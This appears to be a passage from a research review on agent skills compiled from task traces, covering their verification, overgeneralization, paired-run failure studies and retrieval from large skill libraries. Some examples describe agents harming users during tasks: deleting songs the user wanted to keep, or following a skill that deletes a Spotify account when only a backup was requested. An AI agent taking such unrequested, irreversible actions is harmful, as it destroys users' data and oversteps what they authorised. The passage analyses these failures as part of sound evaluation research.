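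In these tests the agent learned from its own runs, and a model judged which ones had succeeded. On another benchmark, the researchers noticed that incorrect runs led to incorrect workflows, which made the agent perform worse. A correct workflow can also fail when the agent runs it as one fixed sequence. For example, when a user enters "New York" on a flight-booking site, the site may show a list of nearby airports, and an agent following the fixed sequence picks one without reading the list.

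Newer systems often produce a SKILL.md package. Huang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) that the package's header can include compatibility requirements and approved tools. The system can therefore use the header to record some of the circumstances in which a procedure worked.

### Compiling skills from verified traces

Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Doing*, describe a commercial service that compiles traces into SKILL.md packages and checks the material at almost every step. They work for Zep, which sells the service, so they are evaluating their own product.

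The service stores each trace with its outcome and a record of who or what verified it. An agent's report of its own success is weak evidence, while confirmation from a registered tool, an authorized person or an external system is strong. Only strongly verified successes can support a new skill. Failed runs can supply warnings but not steps. The service groups retries with the original attempt so that they don't count as independent successes.

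The compiler works on one kind of task at a time. A language model called the Reflector reads the traces and proposes changes, such as adding a skill, patching part of one, merging similar skills or reporting a conflict. It must cite the events behind each claim and replace names and identifiers with placeholders. Ordinary code checks that the cited events exist, and scanners reject leftover personal data and instructions from a tool's output. Another model, the Curator, then marks each claim as supported or unsupported and decides what to do with the proposal.

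The service never runs the finished skill, because it would need every customer's tools and passwords. It leaves such tests to the customers, who can require a skill to pass them before it is approved. By default, a skill that passes the other checks goes into use without human review, even if it comes from a single task.

After that, its rank in search results depends on how well its text matches the request and on a weight:

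w = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

Here n is the number of separate tasks that support the skill, t is the number of verified uses, s is how many of those succeeded, and k determines how much the initial estimate counts. If k is 4, a skill based on one task starts with a weight of 0.5. If its first three uses fail, its weight drops to 2/7, or about 0.29. If 18 of its first 20 uses succeed, its weight rises to 20/24, or about 0.83.

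Like utility in ACT-R, this weight is a single number used in every situation. It also gives the skill credit for tasks the agent would have completed anyway. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled comparison can estimate a skill's effect.

### What the executing agents saw and gained

For their own comparison, Chalef and colleagues had a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, which they call the teacher, attempt every task in three benchmarks. The service compiled skills from the teacher's verified successes. Three cheaper models, which they call executors, then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills. The executors were GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

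In runs with skills, the executor's prompt listed skill names and descriptions, and the executor could use a tool to read the body of any listed skill. The body gave the conditions of use and the steps but not the citations, so the executor couldn't tell whether a step appeared in many traces or only one. Executors read at least one skill in 93 to 100 percent of these runs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Teacher's pass rate | Executors without skills | Executors with skills | Gain in points |
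|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench banking (customer service for a bank) | 97 | 57.2% | 13.1–46.4% | 21.6–52.8% | 5.2–15.5 |
| AppWorld (writing code to operate nine simulated apps) | 147 | 97.3% | 68.5–92.7% | 87.3–98.0% | 4.5–18.8 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office operations under written policies) | 625 | 52.8% | 27.7–49.9% | 37.9–58.3% | 8.4–11.4 |

The ranges cover every combination of executor and reasoning effort, which the paper calls a cell. Pass rates rose in all 26 cells. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, each executor did better with skills at its lowest effort than without them at its highest. But in AppWorld, the list of 62 skills added about 2,300 tokens to every model call, and executors used more tokens per passed run in seven of nine cells. They used fewer in every cell of the banking benchmark, where the tasks are longer.

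Most of the gain came from repeating what the teacher had done. Executors gained 17 points on banking tasks that the teacher passed in all four attempts, but only 0.6 points on tasks it never passed. AppWorld allows a closer comparison because each scenario has three variants with different values. On 96 tasks, a skill cited the teacher's run on the same task, and executors gained 5.9 to 22.2 points. On another 48 tasks from the same scenarios, the skills cited only runs on the other variants, and scores changed by −1.4 to +2.1 points, except for a 9-point gain by GPT-6 Luna at low effort. These models have little room to improve on AppWorld, but the comparison gives little reason to expect much transfer even between variants of one scenario.

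The evidence for transfer is better in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A small model, Qwen3-8B, played 204 training games, and the service compiled 22 skills from them. In rooms the model hadn't seen, the skills raised its success rate from 42.8 to 75.4 percent, although the rate on tasks involving two objects fell from 41 to 37 percent. The prompt in that test always contained the same worked example, which often showed a different type of task. In another test, where the example matched the task, the skills raised the rate from 74.6 to 82.8 percent, so one relevant example provided much of the same help as the skills.

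The skills also caused losses. Chalef and colleagues count a task as won if an executor passes at least two of three runs with skills and at most one of three without them, and as lost if the reverse happens. In each EnterpriseOps-Gym cell, executors won 73 to 94 of the 625 tasks and lost 14 to 32. Chance accounts for some of both. A model with a 50% chance of passing a task, with or without skills, will win and lose that task a quarter of the time each. In 3 to 9 of each cell's losses, though, the teacher had passed the task and the executor had read the skill for that task.

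### A skill that kept the wrong rule

Chalef and colleagues trace one failure to the text of a skill. In AppWorld scenario 229360a, one variant requires items that are "liked and downloaded", and another requires items that are "liked or downloaded". The compiler kept only one of these rules, which is wrong for the other variant, and in two cells the executors did worse on this scenario with skills than without. The paper doesn't specify which rule the compiler kept.

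*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* includes a similar AppWorld task, in which the agent removes songs from a Spotify library unless the user has both liked and downloaded them. Suppose a user has liked 40 songs in the library and downloaded 30, including 20 of the liked ones. The agent should keep 20 songs if the user asks for "liked and downloaded" but 50 if the user asks for "liked or downloaded". An agent that follows an "and" skill when the user asked for "or" therefore deletes 30 songs that the user wanted to keep, and an agent that makes the opposite mistake leaves 30 songs that it should have removed.

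Traces of two such tasks look almost the same. In both, the agent logs in, fetches the library, the liked songs and the downloaded songs, and filters one list against the others. According to Chalef and colleagues, the danger is merging similar procedures that have opposite rules.

The service's checks are poorly suited to catching this. If both runs succeeded, each rule has a verified trace behind it, so the Curator can correctly mark either one as supported. The scanners look for names, identifiers and passwords, so they would not flag the word "and". The compiler could have reported a conflict only if it had detected that the two rules were incompatible.

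The trace behind the cleaning robot's chunk contained nothing about exam notices. The AppWorld tasks, by contrast, did contain the distinction between "and" and "or", but the compiler discarded it. Separate skills for "and" and "or" would fix the problem, but it would be simpler to make the rule for combining the lists a parameter that the agent sets to match the user's request.

An executor could also have avoided the error by following the request where it contradicted the skill. Some may have done so, since skills led to a loss in only two of the nine cells. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) lists following a skill too rigidly and using it in the wrong context among the ways that skills fail.

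### What a successful trace cannot show

A successful trace shows that a series of steps worked once, in one situation, but not which features of the situation the result depended on. In one of the ALFWorld skills, the agent goes to a cooling appliance, expects to find it closed, and opens it before cooling the item. If the agent opened the appliance in every run, the traces can't show whether it had to. The service can cite the event in which the agent opened the door, but the citation proves only that the agent opened it.

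A skill may also exclude a method that works, because the agent never tried it in the trace. *HexaShell* (2026) compares robot agents with and without skills on tasks such as making toast. The toast skill includes advice against passing a slice from one arm to the other. In three cluttered layouts, the agent with the skill carried each slice with one arm and dropped one, while the agent without the skill passed the slices between its arms and succeeded. Excluding a method can also help. In five other episodes, the agent without a skill used up its remaining steps on a repair that the skill rules out, such as straightening a box.

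Permissions are easy to miss because a trace in which the agent had permission looks like one in which it didn't need any. The support agent refunded the lamp without asking anyone, so a skill based on that run will have no step for asking. *Skill-SD* (2026), which uses skills to train a model, contains a more serious example. An agent saves a user's Spotify library to a file and then deletes the user's account. A model wrote a five-step skill from this trace. The last step begins "Delete Spotify account", with no condition that the user asked for this. If an agent followed every step for someone who only wanted a backup, that person would lose the account.

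### Testing on the source task and on other tasks

Many systems check only that the original run succeeded, without testing the skill written from it. In *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, a new skill enters the library only if the agent succeeded at the task it came from. But a model writes the skill after the run, and may leave out a step or add one. Having an agent repeat the task with the finished skill would expose many such mistakes. It wouldn't expose a missing condition, because the same task still meets that condition. The lamp still costs $30, and the customer still reports the damage after two days.

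Related tasks make a better test. In *SkillMaster* (2026), an agent attempts several held-out tasks with and without each proposed skill. A failed attempt scores 0, and a successful one scores

1 + (M − steps) / M,

where M is the maximum number of steps. If M is 50, a success in 10 steps scores 1.8 and a success in 40 steps scores 1.2. This compares the skill with what the agent can do without it, which Zep's search weight doesn't. But rewarding speed can favor a skill that omits a check. A refund skill that never looks at the approval limit saves a step on every cheap item and therefore scores higher, until a test includes an expensive one.

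A tester may need many tasks to find a refund that exceeds the limit. If 5 percent of refunds exceed it, ten tasks picked at random have a 60 percent chance of including none (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The tester needs 59 tasks for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If all the test tasks come from a week when the shop sold only lamps, no number of them will be enough.

*Evidence Over Plans* (2026) tested skills on 300 task variants that changed a task's contents but kept its overall workflow, and the skills still improved results by 3.3 to 5 percent. This is evidence that the skills didn't depend on particular values. Because the variants kept the same workflow, the test can't show whether an agent would use the skills on a task that needs a different one.

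Designers can also alter the environment. *EnvHarness* (2026) changed ALFWorld environments while the agent was learning, so that its usual routines no longer worked, and then tested the skills on a type of task that the agent hadn't practiced. Skills learned in the changed environments scored higher than skills from the original ones on four of the six task types, and by 3.1 points on average. They scored 16.4 points higher on cleaning tasks but 8.7 points lower on heating tasks.

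In *EnvLunch* (2026), an agent must find a sequence of actions that produces a given result in the original environment and the right result in several altered copies. For example, suppose the agent must output the number of unpaid invoices, which is 12 in the original. Printing "12" passes there but fails in a copy with nine unpaid invoices, while counting them passes in both.

Varied source tasks didn't prevent overgeneralization in the "and"/"or" case, because the compiler merged the variants. Running both variants with and without the finished skill would have had a good chance of revealing the problem. To catch the problem in the Spotify skill, a tester would have to think of a user who wants only a backup, then check both that the file is correct and that the account still exists.

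## Paired runs: tasks an agent fails only when it has a skill

Without a no-skill baseline, comparing tasks where an agent used a skill with tasks where it didn't can give the wrong answer about whether skills help. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B math problems and a searchable library of eight skills. The model tended to search the library on problems that were already easier for it. It scored 14 percentage points higher on the problems where it retrieved a skill than on the rest, which made the skills appear to help. Without the library, the gap between the same two sets of problems was 39 points.

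### How the pairs work

*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of runs to study why skills make agents fail. Each pair has a target run, in which the agent has the skill under study, and a reference run, in which it has no skill or a different one. Both runs use the same task, files, software environment, model (Claude Opus 4.6) and automatic tests. If the target run fails the tests and the reference run passes, the pair is a candidate for a functional failure. If both pass but the target run uses far more tokens or time, the pair is a candidate for an efficiency regression.

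The tasks came from earlier versions of two benchmarks that supply skills with their tasks, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). For each supplied skill, Dong and colleagues searched two public sites for up to five similar ones. A task with six skills yields 6 pairs that compare a skill with no skill and 6 × 5 = 30 pairs that compare one skill with another, so the 574 tasks could yield at most 20,664 pairs.

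The runs produced 665 candidates. Dong and colleagues kept 307 after removing duplicates, cases with too little evidence and cases where the tests had probably rejected acceptable work.

| Outcome of the target run | Reference run | Candidates | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | No skill | 70 | 38 |
| Failure | Another skill | 245 | 87 |
| Much higher cost | No skill | 159 | 128 |
| Much higher cost | Another skill | 191 | 54 |
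| Total | | 665 | 307 |

Only 38 of the 125 failures are cases where the agent failed with a skill and passed without one. In the other 87, the agent passed with a different skill. When a failure appeared in both kinds of comparison, Dong and colleagues kept only the no-skill version, so in most of these 87 cases the agent would probably have failed without a skill too. Those skills didn't help, but they weren't necessarily worse than having no skill.

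### What one reference run can prove

A successful reference run shows that the agent can do the task in this environment and that the tests accept a correct answer. But the skill may not be why the other run failed, because a language model can pass a task once and fail it the next time.

Suppose an agent passes a task 80 percent of the time with any of six skills or with none. If it attempts the task seven times, once without a skill and once with each skill, the chance of getting both a pass and a failure is 79 percent (1 − 0.8⁷ − 0.2⁷ ≈ 0.79). The task would then produce a candidate failure even though the skills made no difference.

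In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues also ran each pair once, and the two scores differed by at least 50 points in 240 of their 3,920 pairs. The run with the skill was worse in 118 of these and better in 122. A researcher who collected only the losses would have 118 apparent cases of harm and would miss that large gains were just as common.

Dong and colleagues tried to rule out chance failures by reading the records of both runs and finding where they diverged. This is good evidence that the skill caused the failure when the agent visibly copies a mistake from it. But a reviewer who knows that a run failed may find a plausible cause even if it failed by chance. A language model given the same runs and the list of possible causes chose the same specific cause in 111 of the 125 failures, which suggests that the categories are clear. Repeating each run several times would be a better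 test of whether the skill was responsible.

### What went wrong in the 125 failures

| Category | Cases | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability mismatch | 2 | The agent applies a skill to a task outside its scope |
| Environment mismatch | 13 | The agent tests its work with different software from the graders' |
| Implementation fault | 86 | The agent gets a required part of the task wrong or omits it |
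| Misplaced output | 24 | The agent saves a plausible result in the wrong place |

In 46 of the 86 implementation faults, the agent did a required part of the task incorrectly. In 36 it left a part out, and in 4 it spent so long on the skill's preliminary steps that it never finished.

One of the incorrect results comes from a spreadsheet task that asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. In the target run, the agent computed (exports − imports) / GDP but didn't multiply by 100, as it did in the reference run, so its values were about 100 times too small. A spreadsheet skill could lead to this error, since a cell formatted as a percentage displays 0.05 as 5%. But agents can make the same error without a skill, and the published example doesn't quote any line of the skill that calls for a ratio instead of a percentage.

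The skill's influence is clearer in an example where the agent left out a requirement. The agent had to build a demonstration of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages in a set of documents and gives them to a language model. The task required the user to be able to change the length of the passages, their overlap, the number retrieved and the parameters of the model. The skill's example covered the passage settings but not the model parameters, and the agent's program also left them out. In the reference run, the agent added a setting for the model's name. With the skill, the agent followed the example as if it were complete, even though the task listed the missing item.

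In one case of environment mismatch, the agent had to add a module to an old copy of openpyxl, a Python library for spreadsheets. The old copy didn't work with the installed version of Python. In the target run, the agent installed a newer openpyxl and tested its module with it, but the graders' tests used the old copy. In the reference run, the agent repaired the old copy by changing an outdated import.

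Han, Zhang and colleagues describe a case where an agent with a skill put files in the wrong place. The task asked for four GitHub workflow files, which define automated jobs, at named locations in a folder called "ci". The skill contained a template for almost the same kind of file, whose first line placed it in ".github/workflows", where GitHub looks for a repository's own workflows. With the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its files under ".github/workflows" and failed 14 of 16 checks. Without it, the model used the locations in the task and passed all 16. The template's location is right for most repositories, but this one stores starter files for other people to copy. The same error caused failures in two more tasks with this skill, so it is unlikely to be an accident.

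### Why so few failures come from the trigger

Most of these failures involve over-general content, such as a default, example or location that is wrong for the task. Only the two applicability mismatches suggest a problem with the trigger. In the published example, which isn't typical, the agent loaded a skill for building applications while working on a software library, decided that the task was outside the skill's scope, and didn't create the example files that the task required.

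Dong and colleagues chose skills in a way that made trigger errors unlikely. The benchmarks' own skills already matched their tasks, and they added a public skill only if its name and description had a similarity score of at least 0.7 with those of a supplied skill, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. This filter removed most skills on other topics, but it didn't compare the instructions, so a skill could pass and still contain steps that were wrong for the task. The agent could also decline to load a skill that seemed irrelevant. The figure of 2 in 125 therefore can't show how often an agent would load the wrong skill from a library of thousands.

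*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested triggers more directly, by checking whether six models left a skill alone on 53 tasks that shared its topic but didn't need its procedure. Many of the errors came from requests for documents in the skill's subject area. The models disagreed on nine tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each loaded the unneeded skill on seven of them. Models that followed needed skills well tended to be worse at leaving unneeded ones unused.

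### Tasks that pass at a much higher cost

For the 182 efficiency regressions, Dong and colleagues required that both runs pass, that the target run use more tokens and more time than the reference run, and that at least one of these more than double. If a reference run uses 60,000 tokens and takes 10 minutes, a target run with 130,000 tokens and 11 minutes counts, but one with 130,000 tokens and 9 minutes doesn't, because it was faster.

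| Source of the extra cost | Cases |
|---|---|
| Excessive verification after the main work | 67 |
| A heavier method of producing the result | 30 |
| Excessive exploration before starting | 17 |
| Length of the skill's main text | 43 |
| Supplementary files | 3 |
| Installing or repairing software the skill led the agent to use | 22 |

In the 67 verification cases, the agent kept testing, rebuilding or working through a checklist after it had produced its result. Dong and colleagues' example of the skill format tells the agent to run every test and fix all failures before stopping. If an agent with this skill changed one line in a project where 30 unrelated tests already failed, it could spend hours fixing those failures. This termination condition, T in Jiang and colleagues' definition, would suit a major rewrite but is too demanding for a small change.

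A pair counts as an efficiency regression only if both runs pass, which excludes pairs where extra testing catches an error that makes the reference run fail. This makes verification look more wasteful than it is. One skill in *SWE-Skills-Bench* helped mainly by making the agent test its work. Without the skill, an agent using GPT-5.4 mini installed the necessary testing software in only four of ten tasks and submitted untested code in the other six. With the skill, it ran the tests in all ten, and its average score rose by 41 points. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the amount of verification to the size of the change, the uncertainty of the task and the remaining budget.

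The skill's text stays in the context window after the agent loads it, so it adds input tokens to every later model call. Li and colleagues found that the median SKILL.md file has about 1,200 tokens. Over 40 calls, a file of that length would add about 48,000 tokens of instructions to the model's input.

These are newer forms of the utility problem, but they don't show that skills usually slow agents down. Dong and colleagues selected the worst pairs, and a single run can take unusually long for other reasons. They also cite an earlier version of *SWE-Skills-Bench* that reported token increases of up to 451 percent. But in *SkillsBench*, average running time didn't rise materially for any model family.

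### Average gains and the tasks that get worse

Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model tools and manages its context. Each combination attempted each of 87 tasks three times with expert-selected skills and three times without. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The largest gains came where a skill supplied knowledge that the agents lacked. On a flood-risk task, for instance, a skill that named the standard statistical method for estimating floods raised the pass rate from 1.9 to 68.5 percent.

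Pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills on such tasks and found three patterns of harm:

- **A method that is heavier than necessary.** On a task about adaptive cruise control, the skill directed agents toward a more principled but more complicated form of optimization, which left less room for a simple answer that would have passed.
- **A recipe that replaces a better approach.** In scheduling exams and translating Python code into Scala, a generic recipe displaced methods that the agents would otherwise have used. This resembles masking in Groundworld, except that the inferior method can also fail.
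- **A tool that the agent can't debug.** On a task with the network security program Suricata, the skill committed agents to a tool or format that they couldn't repair when something went wrong.

They attribute all three to skills that prescribe one correct method without stating its limits or offering a simpler alternative. The patterns are plausible, but the losses behind them are small. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four runs, and the drop on the Scala task amounts to one.

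An average over 18 combinations can also hide harm to some of them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran the 87 tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. On 32 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Chance probably explains some of these mixed results, but some agents in the recorded runs also struggled to carry out or adapt a recommended procedure.

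Conditions in *SkillsBench* favored skills. Reviewers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference, and the skills came from the top quarter by quality. Even so, the five tasks with the longest skills gained only 0.7 points, while tasks with short or medium-length skills gained about 20.

Agents' pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with agent-written skills than with no skill in the three combinations tested. One agent inspected the task and wrote a skill without solving the task, and a fresh agent then attempted it with that skill. In most of the runs that Li and colleagues examined from two of these combinations, the second agent never opened the skill. In another case, the skill stated that the coordinates in a 3D scan were in millimeters and included a script to convert them. The second agent ran the script without checking, and the mass it calculated was wrong by a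 factor of about 1,000. The task must have been ambiguous, since its maintainers later changed the tests to accept the millimeter reading as well. The experiment is also a poor guide to skills compiled from successful traces, because the agent that wrote the skill had no successful run to learn from.

### Little average effect on software tasks

*SWE-Skills-Bench* found almost no benefit from skills, which raised the average share of checks passed from 76.6 to 76.9 percent. Han, Zhang and colleagues tested 98 public software engineering skills on ten tasks each, with four combinations of model and harness. In the runs with a skill, they loaded it at the start, so the results don't depend on whether the agent would have chosen to load it.

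They classified 92 skills as having no detectable effect, four as helpful and two as harmful. At a 5 percent significance level, about five of the 98 skills could appear helpful or harmful even if none had any effect, so some of these six may be false positives. Two of the six each had an effect in the same direction in all four combinations. A skill for the configuration library Viper raised scores by 17.7 points on average, and a skill for Python's asyncio library lowered them by 17.0. Every run with the Viper skill used the library, compared with half of the runs without the skill.

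The two benchmarks differ partly because their creators chose tasks differently. *SkillsBench* kept tasks that were hard without specialist knowledge and required a run to pass every test. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, a language model wrote the tasks from the skills, and the agents passed about three quarters of the checks without the skills. A skill that repeats what the model already does adds little, but its templates can still lead the agent away from the task's instructions.

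### Skills that agents follow only in part

An agent can also do badly because it doesn't follow a skill closely enough. Han, Xu and colleagues scored how well eight models followed 79 skills. A run gets 0 if the agent never opens the relevant skill. Otherwise,

score = 0.7 × C + 0.3 × B,

where C is the weighted share of required steps that the agent completes and B is the weighted share of prohibitions that it respects. An agent that completes 30 percent of the steps and respects half the prohibitions scores 0.36. One that completes 60 percent and respects them all scores 0.72.

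Han, Xu and colleagues paired 779 runs in which the agent had opened the relevant skill with runs by the same model on the same tasks without any skills. Agents completed less of the task with the skill than without it when their score for following the skill was below about 0.5, and more when it was above that. The researchers explain that an agent that only partly follows a skill commits to a tool or format without carrying it through. For example, if a skill calls for writing a report in LaTeX and converting it to PDF, an agent that skips the conversion delivers neither the PDF nor the ordinary document it would have written without the skill.

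The threshold is approximate. The score and the outcome come from the same run, so a run that stalls for an unrelated reason will do badly on both. Scores also varied when the researchers graded the same run again, especially in the middle of the range. Still, the result suggests that ignoring the parts of an over-general skill that don't fit is not enough, and that the agent also has to replace them with something that works with the rest of the procedure.

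Cho and Park examined cases where an agent solved a short programming task without skills but failed after retrieving some. They used two older models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the 429 pairs of runs where the agent retrieved skills, the skills turned 13 failures into successes and 85 successes into failures, an imbalance too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 then classified how the agent used the skills in each of the 85 harmful cases.

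| How the agent used the skills | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ignored them or worked independently | 58 |
| Used them appropriately | 10 |
| Misapplied or overapplied them | 8 |
| Gave an answer in the wrong format | 8 |
| Unclear | 1 |

Human reviewers checked 50 of these cases. They agreed fairly well on whether the agent had used the skills, but less well on the finer categories. By this count, at most about a fifth of the failures could come from following a skill's content.

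Cho and Park also replaced the skills with uninformative filler text, and both models still did worse than without retrieval. On the same tasks, the filler harmed DeepSeek-V3.2 at least as much as the real skills did. Searching for a skill and receiving extra text can therefore disrupt an agent even when the text contains no bad advice. Comparing runs with and without a skill can't separate this disruption from the effect of the skill's instructions, but adding a third run with filler of the same length could.

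## Choosing a skill from a large library

In most of the paired runs, researchers had already matched a few skills to the agent's task, but an agent with a public library has to find the right skill itself. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites a count of publicly listed skills that rose from 2,179 to 40,285 within three weeks. At 100 tokens per description, an agent that read them all would have to process about four million tokens before every task.

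### Three ways to select a skill

The cheapest method compares texts. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A program ranks the skills by the cosine similarity between the task's list a and each description's list b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. The ranking shows which skill is about the same subject as the task, but not whether the skill's conditions hold.

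A language model can also read the task and the skill descriptions and choose skills before it starts work. Or the agent can have access to the whole library and open skills as it works, which is how SKILL.md packages normally operate. Designers often combine these methods, for instance by having a model choose from the 100 skills that rank highest in an embedding search.

All three can fail when two tasks share their wording but differ in one condition. Suppose an online shop's agent has two skills for canceling orders. The skill for orders that haven't shipped refunds the customer at once. The skill for orders that have shipped waits for the parcel to come back before refunding the customer. Two customers both write "Please cancel my order for the blue lamp," but one lamp is in the warehouse and the other is on a truck. No comparison of texts can separate these requests, so the agent has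 to look up the shipping status before it chooses a skill.

In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) tested a simpler kind of confusion with two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose correctly. When Li used a library of the same size made up of pairs of similar skills, such as one that adds numbers and one that averages them, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percent.

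### The same traces as a skill and as a workflow record

Finding the right skill matters only if the skill helps. *Demystifying Agent Skills* tested whether skills help on tasks that agents sometimes passed and sometimes failed. The researchers collected five traces at a time and distilled each set into a SKILL.md file. They also made a workflow record from each set, which is a cleaned-up account of what the agent did. Agents then attempted the task with the record, with the skill or with neither. This was the same task that the traces came from, so the experiment was a weak test of transfer.

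In 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9 percent of the time with the skill, 55.9 percent with the workflow record and 59.1 percent with no stored experience. The skill's advantage over the record was 6.06 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.76 to 11.36. Its advantage over no stored experience was 2.84 points, with an interval from −2.27 to 7.95, so it could be due to chance. The comparisons are not fully independent, because they cover 88 tasks, each with six different sets of traces.

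One task shows how distilling a trace can help. The agent had to make a shop's checkout respond in under 800 milliseconds while still calling several outside services. With no stored experience, the agent's checkout responded in 7 milliseconds but failed a test that checked whether it had called the services. With the workflow record, the checkout requested the user's details and the shop's settings at the same time, waited for both, and then requested the user's profile, taking 915 milliseconds in total. The skill included the advice to start each request as soon as the information it depends on arrives. With the skill, the checkout requested the profile without waiting for the settings, since the profile depends only on the user's details, and took about 712 milliseconds.

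A language model compared the three runs in each set and classified what had happened. Workflow records often gave the agent too much to read and repeat, and 10.6 percent of workflow runs timed out, compared with 4.4 percent of skill runs. Skills reduced failures in setting up the software environment from 5.3 percent without stored experience to 0.2 percent. But in 10.0 percent of skill runs, the agent misapplied or ignored the guidance, compared with 0.8 percent of runs without stored experience. This category includes both following a skill too rigidly and not following it at all. The classifications are also approximate, since the model credited a skill for the success of 10.4 percent of the runs that had no stored experience.

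### Skills written from failed runs

Each task had six sets of traces, ranging from five successes to five failures. The researchers also had the model write a second version of each skill without telling it which traces had succeeded. The table gives success rates for both versions, starting with the one written with known outcomes.

| Benchmark and agent | No stored experience | Five successes | Three successes, two failures | Five failures |
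|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Codex | 59.4% | 75.5 / 76.8% | 78.1 / 58.7% | 51.6 / 38.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Gemini | 50.0% | 79.2 / 42.3% | 74.6 / 40.0% | 47.7 / 43.1% |
| SkillsBench, Codex | 50.8% | 72.5 / 66.7% | 62.5 / 55.8% | 45.0 / 35.0% |
| SkillsBench, Gemini | 47.6% | 74.3 / 61.9% | 66.7 / 41.0% | 41.0 / 40.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Pro, Codex | 53.9% | 74.5 / 83.6% | 73.3 / 57.6% | 43.0 / 37.6% |
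| Terminal-Bench Pro, Gemini | 56.2% | 66.9 / 61.5% | 54.6 / 63.8% | 46.2 / 51.5% |

When the writer knew the outcomes, skills written from five successes beat the baseline of no stored experience in all six rows, and skills written from five failures fell below it in all six. A failed trace can show what to avoid, but the writer has to guess what would have worked. With one success among the five, the skills beat the baseline in every row, though Gemini's margin on Terminal-Bench Pro was less than a point. These results support Zep's policy of not taking steps from failed runs. They also help explain why the average advantage was only 2.84 points, since a sixth of those comparisons used skills written entirely from failures.

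Hiding the outcomes lowered success in 28 of the 36 combinations of benchmark, agent and trace set. Without outcomes, the writer may copy steps from failed traces. The researchers conclude that hiding outcomes has little effect when every trace succeeded, but for Gemini on Terminal-Bench 2.0 it cut success from 79.2 to 42.3 percent, even though there were no failed traces to copy from. The prompts also differed slightly, and the one without outcomes told the writer not to assume that a trace had succeeded, which may have made the writer discard good steps.

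### Pools of 5 to 100 skills

In their library experiment, the researchers gave each SkillsBench task a pool of 5 to 100 skills, made up of the task's annotated skill (the one the benchmark lists as relevant) and distractors. They tested the three selection methods separately, so an agent using one method didn't receive the skills chosen by the others.

| Method and measure | 5 skills | 100 skills |
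|---|---|---|
| Embedding search: precision of the top result | 88.3% | 76.9% |
| Agent's choice from descriptions: precision | 70.0% | 63.7% |
| Free access during the task: precision | 29.6% | 3.3% |
| Free access during the task: task success | 36.4% | 39.3% |

Precision is the share of selected skills that are annotated for the task, and recall is the share of annotated skills that the agent selects. An agent that opens the right skill and 24 others has a precision of 4 percent and a recall of 100 percent. With free access to 100 skills, recall was still between 54 and 74 percent, so agents usually opened the right skill along with many others.

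Much of the fall in precision comes from the larger pool itself. An agent that opens every skill in the pool has a precision of 20 percent with 5 skills and 1 percent with 100, without behaving any differently. Gemini's precision with 100 skills was 0.7 percent, about what it would get by opening every skill in two thirds of its runs and none in the rest. Codex was more selective, but its precision also fell, from 42.3 to 5.9 percent.

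Low precision isn't necessarily harmful, because an agent can open a skill without following it, and a skill that isn't annotated can still be useful. If the annotated skill is "pdf" and the agent opens "pdf-reader" instead, its precision is zero, even if "pdf-reader" explains the task just as well. In pools of five, agents succeeded more often when the distractors resembled the annotated skill (41.7 percent) than when they were dissimilar (35.7 percent) or random (31.8 percent). This is consistent with related skills sometimes helping, but the pattern didn't hold in pools of 100.

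However, the steady success rate doesn't prove that the extra skills were harmless. The library experiment didn't test agents without skills, so success may have stayed level because the skills made little difference, whatever the pool's size. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) includes a more direct test, in which agents scored 3 points lower with a plausible but wrong skill than with none, though that difference could be due to chance.

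### Why similar distractors are the hardest

The kind of distractor mattered more than the number when the researchers tested selection separately from the task.

| Distractors | Embedding search, 5 skills | Embedding search, 100 skills | Choice from descriptions, 5 skills | Choice from descriptions, 100 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar | 96.6% | 93.2% | 78.9% | 77.8% |
| Random | 97.7% | 84.1% | 78.1% | 69.8% |
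| Similar | 70.5% | 53.4% | 53.1% | 43.7% |

A few similar distractors did more damage than 95 or more dissimilar ones. A skill for editing audio will rank far below the right skill for a spreadsheet task, and adding 50 more audio skills won't change that. But a second spreadsheet skill will rank close to the right one, so a small difference in wording can put it first. Random distractors do more damage as the pool grows because a larger pool is more likely to include a close match.

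The researchers used the same embedding model to pick the similar distractors and to rank the skills, which was bound to make the test hard for embedding search. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also had trouble choosing skills from their descriptions, so the difficulty doesn't come only from how the researchers built the pools.

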